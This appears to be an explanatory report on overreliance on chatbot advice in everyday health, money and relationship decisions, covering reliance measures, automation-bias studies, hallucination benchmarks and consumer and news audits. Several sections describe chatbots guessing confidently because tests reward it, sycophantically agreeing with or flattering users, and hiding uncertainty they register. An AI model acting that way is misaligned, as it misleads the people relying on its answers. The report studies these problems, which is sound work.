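# Overreliance on AI advice in everyday decisions: what users contribute, how good the answers are, and what follows

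## What overreliance on a chatbot's advice is

Overreliance on a chatbot means accepting its advice when the advice is wrong, or accepting it without a good reason. People now bring chatbots such as ChatGPT worries about symptoms, savings and partners that they once took to a friend, a search engine or a professional. The outcome depends on what they tell the chatbot, how good its answer is, and whether they check the answer before acting.

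*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a British experiment in which adults read a description of an illness and decided, with a chatbot's help, what kind of care they needed. Two participants read about symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that usually begins with a sudden, violent headache and needs immediate hospital care. They typed very similar messages, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

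User contribution means the facts, aims, limits, questions, objections and judgement that a person brings to the exchange. For these two people, it was what they typed. A doctor would have asked how fast the headache came on, but here the users decided for themselves what to mention. Answer quality means how correct and complete an answer is and how well it fits the user's situation. The users only partly controlled it, since two nearly identical messages got opposite answers.

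Checking means testing an answer against something other than the chatbot, such as a source, a calculation or another person. Calling a medical helpline would count, but typing "are you sure?" would not, because the reply also comes from the chatbot. One participant in the experiment did something like a check, holding back some information and later using it to test the conditions the chatbot had suggested. Another explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

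### Why a wrong answer reads like a right one

A chatbot's confident tone is poor evidence that its answer is correct, because the same process produces true and false sentences, in the same polished prose. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text how likely each word is to follow the words before it. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model is given the provider's hidden instructions, then the user's question, then often some web pages found by a search, and continues from there word by word.

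A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns the patterns of its training text, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. This gives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

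Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average and an admission of ignorance scores zero, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever *p* is above zero. This explains why a chatbot's errors sound like knowledge, but it doesn't determine how often a finished chatbot errs, since the chatbot can search the web or decline to answer.

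Developers also tune models on people's ratings of answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists among the sources of false output. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The same paper cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. So models probably register some uncertainty that their answers don't express.

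### Reliance, and two ways of having too much of it

Reliance means letting a chatbot's answer determine one's own answer or action. It is a behavior, so it differs from trust, which is a feeling. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort, whatever they think of it. Someone with a feverish child at three in the morning may distrust the chatbot and still follow its advice.

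Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Underreliance is failing to use advice that is right, as the second headache sufferer would have done if they had read "seek emergency care" and gone to bed. Researchers have not agreed on these definitions. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views of what appropriate reliance is, each with its own measures.

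"Overreliance" is the hardest of these words to define. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, gives the typical definition: accepting incorrect output from an AI system, or handing it a decision when doing so is inappropriate. A case can meet one part of this definition without meeting the other. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a tax return is due and files on time using the date it gives. The date was right, so the first part doesn't apply. But if the person had no idea how reliable the chatbot is on tax dates and could easily have checked the tax office's own page, accepting the answer was still careless.

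*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) names the two standards. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the accepted advice turns out to be correct, while strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person could expect the AI to do better than they would alone.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Good reason to accept it | Appropriate on both standards | Overreliance by outcome only |
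| No good reason to accept it | Overreliance by strategy only | Overreliance on both standards |

Fok and Weld prefer the strategy standard. They ask whether it was a mistake to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. Similarly, if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should clearly defer to the AI when unsure. Yet under the outcome standard, deferring is inappropriate on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong.

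That seems right as an account of sensible conduct, but outcomes are easier for experimenters to measure. They can plant a wrong answer and see who accepts it, whereas judging someone's reasons requires finding out what that person knew. Most experiments therefore count only the acceptance of wrong advice. This misses users who carelessly accept advice that happens to be correct, and it counts some users as overreliant even though they were careful.

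Fok and Weld say that a good reason to rely on an AI can come from its past record and the features of the case at hand. An experienced photographer, for example, leaves a camera on automatic exposure but overrides it in snow, where it tends to fail. Few people know which kinds of questions a chatbot tends to get wrong. Fok and Weld compare the AI only with the person deciding, but everyday decisions need a wider comparison. Someone with a violent headache can also ring a helpline, so a chatbot that knows more medicine than its user may still be the wrong thing to rely on.

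Some questions, such as whether to leave a partner, have no right answer to grade against. For these, Ibrahim and colleagues propose defining overreliance by results, as relying on the chatbot and not achieving what one wanted. This would make overreliance on relationship and career advice measurable in principle, but the measure would again depend partly on luck, and the objection about the best doctor applies to it in full.

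### Where the idea comes from

Concern about overreliance began with cockpit automation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people work with automated aids that are usually right. Their paper with colleagues, *Automation Bias*, gave that name to errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A commission error is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite signs that it is wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Lying down in the dark room would be a commission error. A user makes an omission error if a chatbot's reply about a new medicine leaves out a dangerous combination and the user never thinks to ask about it.

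Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which a warning system falsely warned pilots of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated missions containing 100 events that called for a response. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. They knew that the aid could err and that their gauges and other instruments never did. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. On average, students with the aid followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without an aid missed an average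 of 0.18 of them.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it, so people can rely too much on an aid and still benefit from it. But the aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so a student who simply obeyed it would have scored 88. Access to perfect instruments added less than a point to that. The result barely counts as complementarity, the term researchers use when a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust does not explain why they followed its wrong instructions.

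Expertise only partly protects against overreliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

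Research on human advisers started from nearly the opposite worry, that people give others' opinions too little weight. This habit, called egocentric discounting, is a central idea in the literature. In the standard experiment, people decide alone, then see the advice and decide again. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, counted 143 studies of advice from 2006 to 2020 alone, in laboratories and in organisations. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* attributes egocentric discounting to people knowing their own reasons for an opinion but not the adviser's. If that is correct, people may discount chatbots' advice less, because chatbots give reasons at length, whether or not the reasons are any good.

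Early studies of advice from computers seemed to contradict one another. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported algorithm aversion: after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, people preferred human judgement even where the algorithm was more accurate on average. Other experimenters found algorithm appreciation, a preference for a computer's advice over a person's, in tasks such as guessing someone's weight from a photograph. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, suggest that the aversion experiments are a poor guide to everyday use, because participants chose only once and never learned the outcome. In later experiments with many decisions, people relied on the computer selectively, based on their own confidence, the computer's stated confidence and its record, and came close to the best possible strategy. So people have no fixed tendency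 to trust or distrust machines. They can judge when to rely on a computer if they have usable signals, but a chatbot's even tone does not give them any.

### What a chatbot changes

A cockpit aid monitors the engine by itself, but a chatbot depends on its user to choose the question and supply the facts. Its answer is limited by what the user thinks to type and what the chatbot finds on the web. Bean and colleagues saw several participants narrow the chatbot's possible replies by asking mostly closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. A mistake in the final decision may therefore have started with the user, before there was any advice to accept or reject.

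The user can also argue back. Some of Bean and colleagues' participants, who had no medical training, steered the conversation away from the chatbot's errors. Arguing with a sycophantic model is risky, because it may change its answer to agree with a user who is wrong. Arguing also makes it harder to apply the two-stage model, in which a person decides and then hears advice, since after ten exchanges it is hard to say whose idea the decision was.

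A chatbot's manner also affects whether people follow its advice. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) had 462 working adults make six factual comparisons, and after each one an AI recommended the option they had not chosen. For half of the participants, the AI first acknowledged their perspective and called their answer understandable. This made them more likely to follow the advice whether or not it was correct, raising the odds of switching from a wrong answer to a right one by a factor of 1.8 and from a right answer to a wrong one by a factor of 1.5. It is less certain whether fluent language by itself worsens automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the idea plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

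Overreliance concerns single decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish it from overdependence, the gradual loss of skill or the emotional attachment that may follow long use. Either can occur without the other. Overreliance also looks different at work and at home. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a brief containing six court cases that a chatbot had invented. The brief went to a court, where other people had reason to look the cases up. When people make decisions for themselves, about a headache, a loan or a marriage, usually nobody else checks the advice, so any checking is left to the person who asked.

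## How reliance is measured and when checking pays

Most experiments on reliance use a two-stage design borrowed from research on human advisers, in which participants answer a question before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Experimenters need the first answer because a final answer that matches the advice is weak evidence of reliance. Someone who already thought a rash was harmless, for example, may not have relied on a chatbot that said the same.

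Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used the design to build two measures that nearly half of those experiments adopted. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues kept only the four in which the advice differs from the first answer, because when the two match and the person keeps their answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves.

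Suppose someone makes 100 yes-or-no decisions, with these results:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Decisions | How it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Set aside |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Set aside |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Correct self-reliance |
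| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Overreliance |

This person started with 70 right answers and finished with 79. They corrected 15 errors by following right advice and gave up six right answers by following wrong advice, a net gain of nine. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out the formulas for four common measures, which give these values here:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
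| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 91 ÷ 100 = 91% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements | 21 ÷ 30 = 70% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Own errors corrected by right advice ÷ own errors that met right advice | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Own right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ own right answers that met wrong advice | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |

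### Why agreement and trust do not reveal overreliance

A second person facing the same 100 decisions might also switch in 21 of the 30 disagreements, but accept right advice all 20 times and wrong advice only once. They would finish with 89 right answers. A third person might accept wrong advice all ten times and right advice 11 times, and would finish with 71. All three people would have an agreement fraction of 91% and a switch fraction of 70%.

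RAIR and RSR do separate these people, but only when read together. Someone who switched at random in 70% of disagreements would have, on average, a RAIR of 70% and an RSR of 30%. The two figures add up to 100% for anyone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often, so only a total above 100% is a sign that someone can tell right advice from wrong. The person in the table exceeds 100% by 15 points, which is not much.

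The same sum casts doubt on one conclusion from Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 199 people to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from a text classifier, a simpler program than a chatbot. Without explanations, participants had a RAIR of 29.59% and an RSR of 71.87%, and the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time, which looks more like a general reluctance to switch. When the program highlighted the words behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 38.87% and RSR barely changed, so the explanations may have helped a little.

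A single overall score can hide how people handle wrong advice. If most of the advice is right, people can raise the score just by accepting more of everything. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, and the experiment found no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

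The rate of overreliance depends on what researchers count. The person in the table gave up six of ten right answers after wrong advice, a rate of 60%. Many experimenters instead count every final answer that agrees with wrong advice. That adds the ten decisions on which the person and the AI were both wrong from the start, which raises the rate to 16 out of 20, or 80%.

Those ten decisions matter more with chatbots than with text classifiers, because of sycophancy. Suppose someone believes their chest pain is indigestion, and a chatbot agrees. If it had disagreed, they might have called a doctor. RAIR and RSR leave this case out because there was no disagreement. The broader count includes it, but does not distinguish it from cases where the person would have stayed at home whatever the chatbot said.

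Measuring reliance on an AI requires watching what people do, because how much they say they trust it is an incomplete guide. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on the AI followed its recommendations more often, but stated willingness accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often people followed them. Kamada, Takahashi and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effects of User Trust in Generative AI on Decision-Making*, had people judge loan applications with ChatGPT 4o mini. Participants' stated trust stayed fairly steady from one application to the next while their reliance went up and down, though the study had only 12 participants. Even when people are seen following advice, they aren't necessarily overrelying on it, since the advice may be right.

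Real conversations fit the two-stage design poorly because people often consult a chatbot before forming their own answer. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, a study of 182 students who used ChatGPT-4 on quiz questions. They coded each of 315 conversations for whether the reply was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the final answer was right. Unlike RAIR, this coding identifies correct replies that didn't address the student's question. But without a first answer, it cannot show what the student would have done alone.

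When the answer is a number, researchers measure reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure. Someone who expects a repair to cost £400, hears £600 from a chatbot and settles on £500 has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Researchers can't calculate this for a long reply about whether to change careers. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, or the reverse, and it is unclear whether either counts as reliance.

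### How accurate a chatbot has to be

Experimenters can also do without the first answer and compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't. Let *q* be the share of questions on which the chatbot is right. The average accuracy of people with access is then:

A(*q*) = *q* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *q*) × (accuracy when it is wrong)

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles, some with optional access to a chatbot, GPT-4o, rigged to be right or wrong at random. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People would therefore do equally well with or without access if *q*, the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, were (45.8 − 31.5) ÷ (71.0 − 31.5), or about 36%.

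| Chatbot alone (*q*) | People with access, A(*q*) | People without access |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 46% | 46% |
| 50% | 51% | 46% |
| 80% | 63% | 46% |
| 95% | 69% | 46% |
| 100% | 71% | 46% |

So a chatbot that is wrong more often than right could still help these people on average. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time (*q* = 95%), people would score about 69%, far below the chatbot alone. Overreliance explains very little of that gap, because wrong answers lower the average by only 0.7 points, while right answers raise it by about 24.

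People lose far more accuracy by not asking the chatbot. They consulted it on only about 54% of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. If everyone had asked every time and still followed right advice 92.7% of the time, they would have got at least 88% of the puzzles right with a chatbot that was 95% accurate.

These estimates assume that people act the same way whatever *q* is, which is probably false. The chatbot in the experiment was wrong about half the time. People using a better one would probably consult it more and question it less, and Steyvers and Kumar cite evidence that people adjust their reliance to an AI's accuracy even without being told which answers were right. Suppose people's accuracy rose to 90% when the chatbot was right and fell to 15% when it was wrong. They would then score about 86% at *q* = 95%,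 but the break-even point would rise from 36% to 41%. The puzzles were also unusual, since each had a tempting wrong answer and the chatbot was rigged to give that answer when it erred, so the 36% figure can't be used to judge how accurate a chatbot must be on medical or financial questions.

### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is largely a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. Earlier researchers had tended to blame cognitive biases or misplaced trust.

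Five studies with 731 people tested the idea. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was right 80% of the time. Having four exits helps the measurement because someone guessing would match a wrong suggestion only 25% of the time, compared with 50% in a yes-or-no task. When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted wrong ones more often in medium mazes than in easy ones, as one would expect if people check less when checking is harder.

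People overrelied less on the AI when its answers were easier to check. In hard mazes, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI highlighted its path, which let them look for a place where the path crossed a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help either, presumably because following them was as much work as solving the maze. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. People also overrelied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

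These results fit the account well, but mazes are a favorable test of it. Tracing a path requires no special knowledge and shows whether the answer is right. By contrast, someone checking a chatbot's advice about back pain may find two reputable websites that disagree. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they do not know whether the results hold when the stakes are high or when a question has no definite answer.

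The account can be turned into a rule for when a check pays:

chance of error × chance that checking finds it × loss avoided > cost of checking

In an invented example, a chatbot says that a £15 charging cable fits a certain phone. There is a 5% chance that it is wrong, and if it is, a 90% chance that checking would reveal the error. A buyer who gets the wrong cable loses £10 after a partial refund. Checking is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.9 × £10, or 45p. If the buyer values their time at £12 an hour, ten minutes reading specifications costs £2, so it makes more sense to buy the cable without checking. If the seller's page lists compatible phones and looking takes one minute, checking costs only 20p and is worthwhile.

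Now suppose the chatbot says a saver can withdraw money early from a fixed-term account without a penalty, and that a mistake would cost the saver £1,500. With the same chances, checking is worth £67.50, and a 20-minute call to the bank costs £4. The call would be worth making even if the chatbot were wrong on only one in 300 such questions.

The rule leaves out the risk that a bad check will lead someone to reject correct advice, which counts against checking. It also leaves out what the user learns from a check about the chatbot's reliability, which helps with later decisions. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) examined 74 simulated scenarios in which a decision-maker could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was the better choice in 32 of them, because the information cost more than it was worth. The decision-makers were AI models, and most of them tested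 too often, so the result concerns the value of checking, not how people behave.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a chatbot's answers, and 51% said they do so selectively, depending on factors such as the stakes and how well they know the subject. One explained, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct". That approach will not catch a fluent mistake about an unfamiliar subject, because the mistake doesn't seem strange.

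A person can also weigh the effort of checking against its benefit sensibly and still go wrong by starting from a bad estimate of how often the AI errs. If the saver believes that the chatbot errs once in 1,000 questions, calling the bank seems worth only £1.35, and skipping the call looks reasonable.

### Is it rational simply to defer?

If a chatbot is right more often than its user, and the user cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, the user will get the most answers right by always following it. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for random errors, which have no pattern that anyone could use to spot them. The person with 100 decisions would have done better by always following the AI, which was right on 80. They got 79 right using their own judgement, because they kept four right answers by resisting wrong advice but lost five by resisting right advice.

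Always following the AI's advice would also have given them an RSR of zero, the worst possible score. So a person can follow a sensible policy and still be rated as overreliant as possible. This person did nothing wrong by the strategy standard that Fok and Weld prefer. Shaw and Nave likewise write that cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, is "not inherently irrational".

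One reply is that users seldom know *q* for their own question. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to use a language model's past successes to predict where it will succeed next. People also don't reliably direct their checks at the wrong answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), the baseline group, which saw no indication of the model's uncertainty, showed no significant difference in how it checked right and wrong answers.

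This reply is weaker than it first appears, because users can justify deferring without knowing *q* exactly. They only need to know that it is higher than their own accuracy, which may be low on tax law or drug interactions. Not knowing *q* is a bigger problem when they decide whether to check an answer, because that decision depends directly on the chance of error.

Errors also cluster in certain topics, so an average can mislead. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time overall, but this combines 99% accuracy on nine-tenths of questions with 59% on the rest. A check costs £5 and catches 90% of errors, each of which would otherwise lose the user £20. At the average error rate, the check saves an expected 90p, which is less than it costs. On the weak topics it saves £7.38. Checking only on those topics is therefore better than deferring everywhere, but only for users who know, or can learn,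 which topics the chatbot is bad at.

For everyday decisions, the strongest objection to always following the better adviser is that some mistakes do much more harm than others. Following the better adviser maximises the number of right answers, but people care about how badly the wrong ones turn out. Suppose someone with a sudden headache counts an unnecessary trip to hospital as a loss of 1 and an untreated bleed in the brain as a loss of 1,000. They should go if the chance of a bleed is above roughly one in 1,000. If a chatbot says the headache is harmless and is right in 99% of such cases, they should still go, because the remaining 1% chance of a bleed is well above that threshold.

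Checking can remain useful even as AI becomes more accurate. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when people should inspect the work of an AI carrying out a task in several steps. It finds that as accuracy improves, checks catch fewer errors and serve more to stop users becoming complacent. It still suggests that future designs consider compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the system seems.

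Ibrahim and colleagues note that errors also become harder to detect as AI improves, because the output is more convincing. If so, a user's hunch that an answer is wrong will become less useful, but the user will still be able to check the penalties with the bank.

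## Tests of answer quality: how often everyday advice is wrong

Whether an answer is worth checking depends partly on how likely it is to be wrong. Researchers estimate this by asking chatbots questions and grading the replies, without testing what users decide. Some use thousands of factual questions with known answers. Consumer groups and broadcasters audit replies to common questions from the public. For questions with no correct answer, researchers ask people who give advice at work to judge the replies. Error rates range from a few per cent to nearly half, largely because the tests count different things as errors.

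### What a hallucination rate measures

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes the hallucination rates that people quote most often for current models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test. A program writes questions from authoritative publications on subjects such as law, health and business, and discards any that are ambiguous or too easy. Each question has one short answer that only an expert would be likely to know. The model can't search the web and is told to answer only if it is confident.

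A second model then marks the reply. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is then:

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate's denominator leaves out every question that the model got right. The rate is therefore the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly, not the share of all questions. If a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, a hallucination rate of 59% means that it answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly. With a rate of 4%, it would answer fewer than two wrongly.

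In autumn 2026 the rates of leading models differed about that much. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and together these figures show how often three of the models were wrong:

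| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, out of all questions | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |

The last column ignores partially correct answers. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked above Opus 5.5 for accuracy, so it must have been wrong on at most about 21% of all questions, despite its rate of 59%.

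The last column matters most to someone reading an answer, because they already know the chatbot didn't decline to give one. On these questions, an answer from Opus 5.5 was about five times as likely to be wrong as one from Argon. The drawback of Argon's caution is that it gave no full answer to about half the questions, compared with about a sixth for Opus 5.5.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Opus 5.5 and Argon have almost equal net scores, 48 and 46, because each wrong answer cancels out one right answer in the firm's scoring. That may be suitable when mistakes do little harm, but someone asking about the dose of a medicine would much rather hear "I don't know" than a wrong number. If a wrong answer counted twice as much as a right one, Argon would lead by about 44 to 31.

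A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score zero. In Artificial Analysis's results as of September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Developers can evidently reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut the guessing rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. Google made a larger cut. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives a rate of 88% for that model in late 2025, and Argon's rate a year later was 4%. The two Google figures come from different versions of the test, so the size of the drop is approximate. It still fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess because their training and testing reward it.

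None of these figures measures how often everyday advice is wrong, because the questions are deliberately hard. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' page for the current version, says the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Everyday questions, such as how to get a refund for a faulty kettle, are much more familiar, and people usually ask them of a chatbot that can search the web. The test is better evidence of what a model does when it doesn't know the answer.

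### Audits of consumer and news questions

Audits come closer to everyday use because the auditors put ordinary questions to the products people use. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes one that the British consumer organisation Which? ran in September 2025. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity and the AI Overviews above Google's search results 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. Which? experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked the 228 answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Perplexity scored highest and Meta AI lowest. ChatGPT, whose default model at the time was GPT-5, came second from bottom.

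Some questions contained a deliberate mistake. One was about how to invest the annual allowance for an Isa, a British tax-free savings account, and gave the allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

Other answers were wrong or harmful in ways that a customer would struggle to notice:

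- ChatGPT, Meta AI and AI Overviews overlooked that only some broadband providers have signed the voluntary code on guaranteed speeds. Meta AI and AI Overviews went on to tell users that they could leave a slow contract without penalty, which is true only of those providers.
- Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who had done a bad job. Which? warns that this could put the customer in breach of contract.
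- ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge high fees for claiming tax refunds, next to the tax office's free tool.

The tax example shows that an answer can cost someone money without containing a false statement. But Laughlin chose these cases because they were worrying, so they show what kinds of mistakes chatbots made, not how often.

A larger audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, does give frequencies. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers to 30 news questions based on real searches. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

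The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Tangermann, in *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them*, misreported this as "the most advanced" chatbots giving wrong answers 45% of the time. The chatbots were free default versions, and the 45% covers several kinds of fault. The most common was poor sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. Typically, the chatbot cited a page that didn't support its claim, or cited nothing. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and 14% left out context that a reader would need.

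Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. Almost all of the gap came from sourcing. The rates of significant accuracy problems were similar for all four, between 18% and 22%. Bad sourcing still matters because it removes the easiest way for a user to check an answer. Even professional journalists reported that reviewing a single answer could take several hours.

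The broadcasters had a stake in the result, since the same report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. The journalists didn't know which chatbot had written which answer, which guards against bias in comparing the chatbots, but they could still have been too strict with all of them. They also applied newsroom standards, and some faults that would embarrass a broadcaster would matter little to someone deciding what to do.

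Answers seem to have improved between the BBC's first audit, in December 2024, and this one. Among answers the BBC graded, the share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the first audit used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the change to free versions may hide some of the progress. But the organisers of the second audit had to settle the questions further in advance, which probably meant fewer fast-moving stories and an easier test.

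Both audits are more than a year old, and developers have since replaced the models behind most of these products, so the percentages are a poor guide to what ChatGPT or Gemini would get wrong today. The same kinds of mistake may persist, especially those caused by the question itself.

### Grading advice that has no right answer

A question about how to stop putting things off has no answer key, so researchers have to rely on people's judgement. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post they collected the top-voted human reply, another highly rated human reply, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They asked 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and personal trainers, to rate the replies without knowing who or what had written them.

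The raters preferred both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 to the top-voted human reply. They found the models' advice clearer, more supportive, better tailored to the person and more likely to work. Their preference was stronger when they considered which advice would help most over several months. They scored GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, but the two models' rankings did not differ significantly when raters ordered the replies from best to worst.

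It's hard to tell how much of the models' lead came from better advice and how much from better presentation. For the 25 posts that Kumar and colleagues used in a second experiment, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top-voted human replies 113. A language model revised the human replies in two ways. When it found and filled gaps on its own, the replies grew to an average of 317 words and ranked first overall, ahead of revised versions of GPT-4o's advice. When it followed criticisms from the first group of raters, the replies stayed at about 120 words and ranked last. The raters may simply have liked longer, more thorough-looking answers.

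These ratings are also predictions, because nobody followed the advice. Kumar and colleagues didn't assess whether the advice was safe, and they had removed posts about self-harm and other crises, where bad advice would do the most damage. The study makes it hard to argue that chatbots generally give worse everyday advice than strangers online, but it compared the models with Reddit users, not with a friend who knows the person or a professional who can ask questions.

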